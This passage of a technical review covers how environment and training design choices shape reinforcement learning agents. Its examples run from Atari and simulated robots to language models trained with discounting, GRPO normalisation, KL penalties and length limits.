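| Fixed, 16 | 100% | 7% |
| Fixed, 60 | 100% | 10% |
| Random, 4 to 8 | 79% | 7% |
| Random, 4 to 16 | 80% | 33% |
| Learned, 4 to 8, single list | 69% | Not tested |
| Learned, 4 to 8 | 77% | 22% |
| Learned, 4 to 16 | 83% | 25% |
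| Learned, 4 to 16 or 32 | 100% | 22% |

An agent that made one decision per second won every game. An agent that chose its own action durations usually picked long ones, however much health it had left and however close the opponent was, and it repeated the same few moves. The scripted opponent could not counter this strategy, and long actions make such a strategy easier to discover because the agent has fewer decisions to get right. Nguyen and colleagues could also train an agent from scratch to beat any of the other characters every time, so all of the scripted opponents probably have a weakness of this kind, though not the same one.

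Learning when to act brought no clear benefit. Agents with learned durations won about as often as agents with random durations from the same range, and the differences of two or three percentage points are well within the margin of error of about eight points. The agent with random durations of 4 to 16 frames had the best average against new opponents and was the only one to win at least one game against each of them. Perhaps the irregular timing kept it from relying on one exact sequence of moves. But there were only 20 games per opponent, and the margins of error ignore differences between training runs, so the advantage of random durations is still a hypothesis to test.

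The discount may have favoured long actions too. The study lists a discount factor of 0.94 for all its agents. If it applies once per decision, as in ordinary PPO code, the effective horizon is about 1 second when actions last 4 frames and 17 seconds when they last 60. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues attribute the benefit of repeating actions to a shorter horizon, measured in decisions, but here the horizon in game time would also have grown fifteenfold.

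Discounting per action gives an agent that chooses its own action durations an incentive to choose longer ones, whether or not they help it fight. A bonus for a win four seconds away counts for about 2% of its value if the agent acts every 4 frames, and about 40% if it acts every 16. Discounting by elapsed time would remove this incentive. With a factor of 0.94 for every 4 frames, a 16-frame action would carry a discount of 0.78.

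### Hiding the background to help an agent generalise

Designers can also influence what an agent learns by changing its observations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) hid everything on the Atari screen except the objects, such as the ball and paddles in Pong. They expected an agent that could not see the background to rely less on irrelevant details and so cope better with changes to the game.

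They trained PPO agents on 12 games, with three random seeds each, using several kinds of input. Object masks keep the appearance of each object and blacken the rest. Binary masks also replace every object with a white rectangle. The comparison agents received the usual stack of grey images. After training, they changed the games and tested the agents without further learning. The table gives scores before and after some of these changes, averaged over the middle half of the test games.

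| Change | Grey images | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: new colours for both players | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
| River Raid: new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 |
| Pong: opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 |
| River Raid: straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |

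Binary masks contain no colours, so new colours are almost guaranteed not to disturb the agent, which makes the Pong result more informative. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents trained on grey images had apparently learned to watch the paddle instead of the ball. Agents with masks relied on the paddle less, although the binary-mask result is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −2 to 20.

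Grey images do not always lead to this shortcut. C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, still scored 18 in the altered Pong without masks. Other researchers trained that agent, so its settings may also have differed.

The masks did worse when the hidden background mattered. In River Raid, the player flies along a river, and the masks hide its banks. Agents with masks learned the original course by playing and scored as well on it as the other agents, but they did badly when the course changed. Unlike the agents with grey images, they could not see the new river. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents with masks scored higher than those with grey images even though they could not see the maze. All the agents did very poorly in a new maze.

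The masks also did not help when the rules of a familiar scene changed. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The agents with object or binary masks never got across when all the cars were stopped, even though this makes the task trivial.

The bias thus protected agents against changes its designers had anticipated, but it removed information that became important under other changes. It also required knowledge of the games. Blüml and colleagues present masking as a general method that needs only a simple object detector, but their experiments took the objects from OCAtari, software built to extract them from Atari games.

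### Why changing one setting at a time misses interactions

If only one setting changes and there are enough runs, a difference in scores shows the effect of that setting in that particular system. The effect may disappear or reverse when another setting changes, as can happen with frame skip and the discount factor. The table gives the effective horizon in frames.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9975 |
|---|---|---|
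| No repetition | 100 | 400 |
| Four repeats | 400 | 1,600 |

Suppose a game needs a horizon of about 400 frames, and learning becomes unstable well before 1,600. DQN's defaults are four action repeats and a γ of 0.99. Removing the repeats alone makes the horizon too short, and raising γ alone makes it too long. Both experiments would make the default look best, although changing the two settings together might work as well or better.

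Interactions also affect comparisons between algorithms. In the 2018 Dopamine experiments, C51 was far ahead of its rivals in Seaquest when each agent used its originally published settings. With Dopamine's common defaults, IQN, a related agent, took the lead early in training. In Space Invaders, the order stayed the same. Up to seven settings had changed at once, including sticky actions and the life-loss rule, so the result shows that settings can change the ranking but doesn't show which ones were responsible. When Castro and colleagues changed only the sticky actions, Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN.

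The computing time needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of settings. With two values for each of four settings, changing one at a time requires five versions of the agent, while testing all combinations requires 16. On five games with five seeds each, that is 125 runs compared with 400. At 11.5 hours per run, one desktop computer would need about 60 days for the 125 runs and 192 days for the 400. Theory can help researchers choose which combinations to test. Frame skip and γ are an obvious pair because both set the horizon, and testing two values of each would take 100 runs, or about 48 days.

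## Experiments that remove hand design from simulated robot tasks

Designers must choose even more settings for a simulated robot than for an Atari game. Besides rewards, discounting and action repeats, they decide whether the agent controls motor forces or joint angles, which of the simulator's variables it observes, and what posture the robot starts each episode in. Many engineers leave the learning algorithm at its default settings and adjust these choices until the robot behaves well.

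### What counts as environment shaping

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, call this work environment shaping. They start from a reference environment, which is a plain simulation of the task. Shaping is any change that designers make to it so that an agent can learn more easily, such as extra rewards or an earlier end to failed attempts. The trained agent must then perform well without those changes, so choosing them is an optimisation problem with two levels:

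π_f = the policy π with the highest J(π; f(E_ref))

best shaping = the f with the highest J(π_f; E_test)

Here f is the shaping, E_ref is the reference environment, E_test is an unshaped test environment, and J is the return that a policy earns in a given environment. The learning algorithm searches for the policy π_f. An engineer usually searches for f by watching the trained robot, changing the environment, and training again.

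In the corridor, for example, clipping rewards and setting γ to 0.99 leads the agent to the coin, so this shaping ranks below any that leads it to the chest.

Park and colleagues distinguish shaping from modelling, which is the work of building the simulation. For a robot that unloads a dishwasher, the racks, the dishes and the definition of success belong to the model, while a bonus for moving the gripper towards a plate is shaping. Starting positions are harder to classify, because real dishes lie in many arrangements and a designer who varies them during training is also describing the task more accurately. Park and colleagues count the choice of starting states and goals as shaping, which affects how one should read some of their results.

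### Removing one design choice at a time

Park and colleagues ran their main experiment on three tasks from IsaacGymEnvs, a widely used collection of simulated robots. A robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, a humanoid runs, and a four-legged robot called Anymal follows speed commands. They replaced one part of the human design at a time with a plain version, trained a new agent each time, and scored every agent in an environment with no shaping.

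| Change to the training environment | Hand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Reward for the task only | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw motor commands | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw simulator state as observation | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal | 141,155 | Not tested | −2,516 |

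The scores are not comparable between robots, but 14 of the 17 removals made the agent worse, often severely. No single component was the most important for every robot. Without the designed reward, the humanoid kept about 70% of its score and the hand kept none.

The code for the hand's actions gives an idea of what designers add. The network chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller converts it into a turning force:

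force = 3 × (target angle − current angle) − 0.1 × (speed of the joint)

If the network keeps its output constant, the finger moves to the corresponding angle and stays there. With raw motor commands, a constant output keeps pushing the finger in the same direction, so the agent has to learn when to brake.

The humanoid's design was much simpler. Its network already output motor forces, and the environment only rescaled them. Removing the rescaling still lowered the humanoid's score by 99%, probably because a network's outputs are small at the start of training and barely move a heavy body unless they are rescaled.

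Early termination stops an episode when the humanoid's torso drops too low or the hand loses the object. Without it, an untrained humanoid spends most of each episode on the floor, where it learns little about running. Removing early termination also removes a hidden penalty for falling. Park and colleagues write that early termination significantly improved training in all three tasks, but they report −45 for Anymal with it and −43 without it. They give one number per version and no measure of spread, so the 2-point difference is not evidence that early termination helped or hurt on Anymal.

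The hand's score more than tripled when it trained with a single goal. By Park and colleagues' definition, an unshaped environment has only one goal, so this agent had probably practised exactly what the test measured. An agent that trained on many goals would have learned skills that did not count in the test. This cannot fully explain the result, because Anymal did far worse with a single goal.

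### How narrow tests and survival bonuses affect walking robots

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) show how much a narrow test can miss. They trained simulated robots with TD3, ten times for each setting, and varied the range of the joints' starting angles. The table gives scores for a two-legged walker.

| Share of each joint's range in the test | Trained on the same range | Trained on nearly fixed postures |
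|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| 1 | 585 | 10 |

Walker agents trained from nearly fixed starting postures scored 2,459 when tested from similar postures, the highest score in the comparison. They would look best on the standard benchmark, although they could hardly cope with an unfamiliar posture. The four-legged Ant also did worse after narrow training, but HalfCheetah did not. Training from a wider range of postures had much less effect on how these two robots learned than on how the walker did. Reda and colleagues think this is because both are stable on the ground and soon settle into similar positions wherever they start.

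They also tested the survival bonus, a reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. They set it to 0, 1 or 5 points during training and excluded it from the test scores. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best result. With no bonus, the walker learned to fall forwards, which earns some reward for forward movement. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance without taking a step.

The survival bonus also affected which type of action worked best. Agents that chose target angles often learned faster at first than agents that chose motor forces, but some ended up with lower scores. A constant set of target angles is enough to hold a standing pose and collect the bonus, so these agents more easily got stuck standing still. To avoid this, Reda and colleagues first trained them from a wide range of postures, then switched back to the standard starting state once they had a basic gait. They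 also point out that designers had built and tuned these benchmarks, including the rewards and starting states, for motor forces.

Other choices mattered for some robots and not for others:

- Repeating actions made the walker and the one-legged Hopper worse. Ant did best with two repeats and the humanoid with three or four.
- Adding the positions of the joints in space helped the humanoid learn faster, even though it could in principle have worked them out from the angles. The walker gained almost nothing.
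- Removing the signals for ground contact hurt Ant, which has six contact points, but not the three robots with fewer.
- Bootstrapping at time limits helped most for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often.

Reda and colleagues caution that these are fairly simple robots and that other algorithms may respond differently.

### Why improving one choice at a time gets stuck

A design can be far from the best even when no single change would improve it, as with frame skip and the discount factor.

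| | Plain reward | Designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain observations | 10 | 5 |
| Designed observations | 8 | 100 |

When both are in their plain version, changing only one lowers the score. A designer who keeps only changes that help would stop at a score of 10 and never find the combination that scores 100.

Park and colleagues looked for such traps in their three tasks. Their search switched one component at a time between its plain version and the human design, always making the change that helped most. Every task had several combinations that no single switch could improve. These differed from one another in at least two components and sometimes in four.

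Some of these dead ends could be due to chance. Six components with two versions each make 64 combinations, and each combination has six neighbours that differ by one switch. If the scores were pure noise, a combination would beat all its neighbours one time in seven, giving about nine dead ends. Differences such as 7,554 against 67 are clearly not noise, but telling how many of the dead ends are real would require repeated training runs.

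*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* accounts for interactions between design choices by varying related choices together. Researchers at Google implemented more than 50 choices, most of them in the learning algorithm, and sorted them into eight groups. For each group, they sampled random combinations of its choices and the learning rate, keeping everything else close to standard PPO settings. Randomizing every choice at once would have been useless because almost every combination would have included a setting that prevented learning.

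Each setting was judged by the 95th percentile of performance among all the agents that used it. This estimates how well a designer could do with that setting after trying about 20 random combinations of the other settings in its group. A setting therefore isn't rated poorly just because it works badly with one particular default.

The discount factor was among the most important choices. Skipping every other frame helped on two of the five robots. Normalising observations, which puts the inputs on a similar scale, was crucial for every robot except Hopper. Normalising the value function's targets was crucial for HalfCheetah and the humanoid but significantly hurt the walker's performance.

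Most surprisingly, the humanoid performed 66% better when the last layer of its policy network started with smaller weights, which made its actions before training nearly the same whatever it observed. Like Park and colleagues' result for raw motor commands, this suggests that the size of an agent's first actions matters a great deal.

The sweep could not detect interactions between groups. For example, observation normalisation and frame skip were in different groups, so the researchers never varied them together. They also left each robot's reward function, available actions and rules for falling as the benchmark's designers had written them.

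### Automating the design with language models

Since rewards, observations and actions are short pieces of code, a language model can write them. Eureka, a 2023 system, prompts a model for several reward functions, trains an agent with each, and includes the best one in its next prompt. Park and colleagues applied the same method to other parts of the Anymal task, using GPT-4 and five rounds of 16 candidates. The human design scored 0.973, where 1 means the robot follows its commands perfectly.

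| Parts that the language model designed | Score |
|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Rewards and observations | 0.196 |
| Rewards and actions | 0.536 |
| All three | No working code |

The language model could replace any one part of the human design as long as people had designed the rest. When it had to design two parts together, performance collapsed. This is consistent with the parts depending on each other, but the search also tried only 80 candidates from a much larger set of possibilities. The test used one robot and a language model that is now several generations old.

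Some recent systems still design only rewards. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises attempts at a reward function as a tree search, and *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) reuses parts of earlier reward functions to reduce the number of training runs.

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, had more success designing rewards and observations together. Their system, LIMEN, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both as programs that take the simulator's raw state as input. LIMEN trains PPO agents on each design and measures how often they complete the task. Claude then receives an earlier design to improve, along with the best designs so far and recent failures. LIMEN keeps a collection of designs that differ in size and complexity, which makes it less likely to get stuck on one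 approach.

Each search tried 30 designs, and Jaswal and colleagues then trained ten new agents with the best one. The joint designs reached success rates of 99%, 99% and 85% on three grid puzzles of increasing difficulty, 48% on a four-legged robot that had to recover from pushes, and 45% on an arm that had to follow a moving target.

Designing only the reward and designing only the observations each failed badly on at least one task. With designed rewards and default observations, agents solved the two harder puzzles 19% and 1% of the time, because the observations did not clearly show how objects related to each other. With designed observations and a reward only for success, the arm never succeeded. However, designing only the reward worked better for the arm than designing both, with success rates of 70% and 45%. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search made the arm's observations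 needlessly complicated.

Feedback from training was essential. When the same model wrote 30 designs for each task without seeing any results, average success on the two harder puzzles was 2.1% and 0.8%. Even with feedback, only two of five searches on the hardest puzzle found a good design, and the other three never passed 10% success. The arm's success rate also fell from 67% during the search to 45% with new agents, probably because picking the best of 30 noisy results favors lucky ones.

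In *Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025), a language model redesigns actions as well as observations and rewards, and then tunes the learning algorithm. The redesign improved results in 83% of the combinations of task and algorithm. Because the model started from standard environments that people had already shaped, this shows that it can improve on human design, but not that it can work without human design.

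The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Wei and colleagues report that Ant's score with TD3 rose 55%, from 3,854 to 5,981, but elsewhere they give the baseline as 4,823, which would make the gain 24%. They also do not make clear whether the robots' scores use the original reward or the redesigned one. Win rates in StarCraft II battles do not have this ambiguity, and they rose from 77% to 94%, from 82% to 85% and from 17% to 23% after both the redesign and the tuning.

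Joint design has therefore become possible for some combinations of components since 2024. The reason LIMEN succeeded where Eureka failed is unclear because the language model, the tasks and the search method all differed. LIMEN does not change actions, starting states or early termination, and it needs a person to supply a reliable measure of success.

Coding agents are beginning to take over modelling as well. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), they build whole simulations and invent tasks for them. The simulations often contain errors, and some tasks are unsolvable or have incorrect rewards. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents set up experiments on real robots, including safety limits, automatic success checks and a way to reset the scene. People assess this set-up and the agents revise it before the robots start learning on their own.

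### Fifteen design choices in power grids

Automated design does not require a language model. Wolgast and Nieße (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, treated the environment's settings like any other settings an algorithm can tune. Their agents had to set the generators and batteries in simulated power grids so that, for example, the grid met demand at the lowest cost without overloading its lines.

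The researchers listed 15 design choices covering rewards, observations, actions, training data and episode length. They soon fixed the episode length at one step because longer episodes did much worse. For each of five grid problems, a search algorithm tried 100 designs, with three short training runs each. It looked for designs that kept costs low and rarely broke the grid's limits.

The automatic designs matched or beat the researchers' earlier manual design on all five problems. On one problem, where the manual design consistently violated the grid's limits, some automatic designs found valid solutions 7% more often than a conventional solver.

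Across the five problems, only two to five of the 15 choices had a statistically significant effect, depending on the measure of success. At the usual 5% level, one would expect slightly less than one of 15 to look significant by chance. Two choices helped fairly consistently:

- The reward left out the cost that the grid already had before the agent acted. The agent cannot change that cost, so including it only obscures the effect of the action.
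- The agent chose a share of the power available at the moment instead of a share of the plant's maximum. A solar plant produces nothing at night, so with the usual scale every night-time action has the same effect and the agent learns nothing from comparing them.

Wolgast and Nieße then retrained agents on two of the problems for longer and tested them on new data. With DDPG, the algorithm used in the search, the automatic designs again beat the manual one on both measures. With another algorithm, SAC, agents trained on one of the automatic designs kept the grid within its limits almost perfectly but had the highest cost errors of all the versions tested. The search had apparently adapted the environment to DDPG as well as to the problem.

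### Necessary knowledge or easy benchmarks

Park and colleagues use the removal experiment mainly to argue that benchmark tasks are artificially easy because people have already done the hardest part, so a good score is weak evidence of how an algorithm would handle a new task. The experiment could also mean that robots need the knowledge people build into these tasks, since agents learned little or nothing when much of it was removed.

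Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019), in *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?*, found a clear case of this. In a common benchmark, a robot arm has to move its tip to a given point. Published versions usually place these points in a convenient box in front of the robot, often without mentioning it. Lewis and colleagues trained a simulated arm with DDPG and changed only the task:

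| Where the goals lie | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|
| Anywhere the arm can reach | 40% |
| In a box around the robot's base | 20% |
| In a box in front of the robot | Nearly 100% |

The arm started from a different posture when goals could lie anywhere, which may explain part of that difference. But it started from the same posture in both box versions, so the box's location also mattered. An algorithm that seems to have learned to reach may have learned to do so only in the easiest part of the arm's range.

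The argument that hand-designed task knowledge is necessary is strongest for current algorithms with their usual settings. Park and colleagues tested only PPO, whose default settings people have spent years choosing on tasks with this kind of shaping. A general technique can sometimes replace part of the hand design. For instance, normalisation puts observations on a similar scale without any knowledge of the robot.

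*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents OmniReset, a method for training agents on a range of difficult object-handling tasks with the same algorithm settings, no human demonstrations and very little reward design. OmniReset starts episodes from many arrangements of the robot and the objects, so the agent practises every stage of a task without first having to reach it by chance. The result is evidence against the need for elaborate rewards, though the choice of starting states is itself a form of shaping. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the robot hand scored 0 when it always started from the same state.

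Current algorithms may need the human design, but the benchmark may still be a poor guide to new tasks because it measures the algorithm and the design together. The most important question for comparing algorithms is whether the one that performs best with the human design would also perform best without it. The removal experiment tested only PPO, so it cannot show this. The power-grid results give some reason to worry that the ranking could change, since a design that suited DDPG did not suit SAC equally well.

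Park and colleagues propose that benchmarks include an unshaped version of each task alongside a human-shaped one, and that researchers count everything it takes to get a robot to work, including the engineering. Running several algorithms on both versions would show whether their ranking changes from one to the other. Even the unshaped tasks would contain some design, because someone has to choose a time limit, a starting pose and a reward for success.

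## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

Training a language model to answer maths questions takes far less environment design than training a robot to walk. The designer supplies the questions and a verifier, a program that checks each final answer. But the designer still decides how long an answer may be, how much each answer counts in an update, and how far the model may change from its starting point. Each of these choices can favour some answers over others.

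### An answer as an episode

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers turn this into a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which Llama 3 chooses from a vocabulary of about 128,000. The environment only adds that token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a maximum length. The reward is usually 0 until the final token, when it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

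An Atari game or a time limit largely determines how long an episode lasts, but a language model's own output mostly determines when its episode ends. Any setting whose effect depends on length can therefore change which answers are best.

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), also defines the objective as an undiscounted sum of rewards. Without discounting, a correct answer is worth 1 at any length, so the expected return is the model's success rate, which most maths benchmarks also measure.

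### Discounting favours shorter answers

If γ is below 1, a correct answer of n tokens is worth γⁿ⁻¹, so longer answers are worth less. The table compares three policies, assuming that each policy's answers all have the same length.

| Success rate | Tokens per answer | Value at γ = 1 | Value at γ = 0.9999 | Value at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 0.800 | 0.761 | 0.486 |
| 80% | 300 | 0.800 | 0.776 | 0.593 |
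| 78% | 100 | 0.780 | 0.772 | 0.706 |

Without discounting, the first two policies tie. A γ of 0.9999 favours the one with shorter answers, with no loss of accuracy. A γ of 0.999 makes the third policy best, although it is wrong more often.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* proves that this tie-breaking holds in general. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p and its correct answers have an average length of L tokens. For γ close to 1, its value is approximately

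p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the second term in the brackets approaches zero, so any difference in p eventually outweighs any difference in L. A Blackwell-optimal policy, one that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1, must therefore have the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest correct answers. The theorem does not limit the length of wrong answers, because they earn 0 at any length.

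The theorem does not provide a practical value of γ, so the researchers searched for the lowest one that preserved accuracy during training. They discounted only the reward for correctness, based on the number of tokens in the model's reasoning. When they counted every token in the response instead, accuracy on grade-school maths questions fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the model sometimes left out formatting that the verifier required or dropped zeros from the end of a long number. They also gave the discounted models more attempts per question, so that they trained on about as many tokens as the undiscounted models.

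| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Average tokens without | Average tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

Answers became 13% to 22% shorter, with almost no loss of accuracy, on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math questions, and MATH, which contains competition questions. These results are averages over three training runs, each tested ten times. Two larger models also gave shorter answers on all four of their tests. One of them, Phi-4, improved from 14% to 19% on the 2025 AIME, a math competition for strong school students, but the AIME has only 30 questions, so this is a gain of one or two questions. In a separate test on a small Qwen model, lower values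 of γ kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) combines a discount with potential-based shaping. It splits the model's reasoning into segments and defines the potential at each boundary as the share of sampled continuations that reach the correct answer. Each segment's discount falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. With a discount of 0.9, a long segment that raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.15 gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.035, while one that raises it from 0.80 to 0.85 gets −0.035. This discourages the model from elaborating once it is likely to be right.

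Ai and colleagues wanted to change the best policy to favour concise reasoning, whereas ordinary potential-based shaping would leave it unchanged. Across three models, accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher and answers used about 30% fewer tokens than with standard training. The method also changed how credit is divided among the tokens within a segment, so the discount may not account for all of the improvement.

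### Two divisions in GRPO

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that does not need a value function. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Every token receives the answer's advantage divided by the number of tokens in the answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that this division biases the training, as does dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same question.

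We first consider the division by length. If half the answers in a group are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

| Answer | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one does. Training therefore discourages wrong answers and encourages correct ones more strongly when they are short. Unlike a discount, this pushes a model that is often wrong toward longer answers.

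Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies the update by about 2 when p is 50% and by about 10 when p is 99% or 1%. The effect is weaker in small groups. In a group of eight, the most uneven result that still gives any signal is seven correct answers and one wrong, or the reverse, which multiplies the update by about 3.

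*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, GRPO increases the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over the questions instead of the average of p, where p is the model's success rate on a question. Both averages are highest when the model answers every question correctly, but an update that helps on one question and hurts on another can raise one average and lower the other. Suppose an update raises the success rate on one question from 90% to 99% and lowers it on another from 60% to 50%. The average success rate falls from 75% to 74.5%, but on the arcsine scale the first question gains 0.44 and the second loses only 0.20, so the update improves GRPO's objective.

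The same division can magnify minor rewards. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when all answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, any side reward for length or format determines the whole update. For example, if all the answers are correct but the shorter half earn 1.00 and the longer half earn 0.99, the average is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The advantages are then 1 and −1, the same as if the longer answers had been wrong.

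When every answer in a group is correct, a discount factor γ close to 1 makes rewards fall almost linearly with length. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the size of the discount, so γ values of 0.9999 and 0.99999 favour short answers almost equally. Choosing a γ very close to 1 therefore limits the pressure to be brief only in groups that also contain wrong answers.

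### Removing the divisions

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They trained a small Qwen model with each method on questions from MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods as the rewards improved. When the improvement slowed, answers kept growing with GRPO, but their length levelled off with Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

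This affects how to interpret DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential model whose answers grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length and check its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may explain part of the growth, though answers also grew somewhat under Dr. GRPO. Because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together, their comparison does not measure the effect of either one alone.

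They also found the division by length in the PPO code of all five open-source packages they examined, although it is not in PPO's formula. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length. People using these packages were therefore training on an objective that differed from the published one, as with common policy gradient code, which omits the discount term.

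*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong answers than when it used only correct ones, which fits the idea that diluted penalties for wrong answers cause much of the growth. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that harder training questions should strengthen the effect, because the model gets more of them wrong. But the bias does not undermine every result obtained with GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected algorithm to repeat its comparison of training on correct answers and training on wrong ones, and found the same trends.

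By November 2026, the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) listed Dr. GRPO among the standard repairs, recommending it when answers keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve.

### The penalty for departing from a reference model

Many training objectives also include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

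objective = average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y sampled from π. It is 0 if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and positive otherwise.

This objective has an exact solution. If R(y) is the reward for answer y, the best policy is

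π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*.

With rewards of 0 and 1, training with the penalty can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most exp(1/β). Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. The best policy is correct about 40% of the time if β is 1, and 99.98% of the time if β is 0.1. If the reference model is correct only once in a million attempts, the best policy with β at 0.1 is correct only about 2% of the time.

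The penalty therefore biases the policy toward what the reference model already does. Two correct answers keep the same relative probability as before training, so if the reference model usually writes long solutions, the best policy does too. As with an entropy bonus, multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten.

This preference is useful when the reward comes from a model that predicts human ratings, because that model is reliable only on text similar to its training examples. Liu and colleagues argue that a verifier does not have this problem, so they leave out the penalty, which also saves memory and computation. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the penalty in its standard objective for verifiable rewards.

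As a compromise, the discounting study used a reference model that the researchers regularly replaced with the current one. They wanted to keep the model from suddenly learning to give very short answers and forgetting how to reason. A moving reference slows the model's change but does not determine where the model ends up. If training fully solved the objective before each replacement, ten rounds with β at 1 would have the same effect as one round with β at 0.1.

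### Length limits and cut-off answers

Training code needs a token limit in case a model never finishes its response. The discounting study allowed 786 tokens for grade-school questions and 2,048 for MATH. One model hit the grade-school limit so often that the researchers raised it to 1,536.

If an answer that reaches the length limit earns nothing, the limit acts like a discount that drops abruptly to zero. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 1, but reasoning that would have reached the same answer after 2,100 tokens earns 0. This is the right objective if users will face the same limit. If the limit only saves computation during training, the model learns to avoid long solutions that would be useful later. This is the mistake of treating a truncation as a termination, and GRPO cannot correct it by bootstrapping because it has no value function. A designer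 could leave cut-off answers out of the update, but then nothing would discourage the model from writing needlessly long answers.

Yang and colleagues describe several methods that deliberately use length limits to shorten answers. ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers over the limit and lowers the limit in successive rounds of training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces the sharp cutoff with a penalty that grows as an answer goes further past a threshold. LCPO states the allowed length in the prompt, which corresponds to giving a game-playing agent a clock. The survey notes that researchers have barely studied how such methods interact with a discount.

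### Prompt templates as part of the interface

A template is the fixed text that surrounds each question. Liu and colleagues tested untrained Qwen models on five maths benchmarks with different templates. The R1 template presents the question as part of a conversation and includes an instruction to put the reasoning and answer between tags. The Qwen template includes an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

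| Average accuracy before reinforcement learning | R1 template | Qwen template | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.9% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 26.5% | 38.2% |

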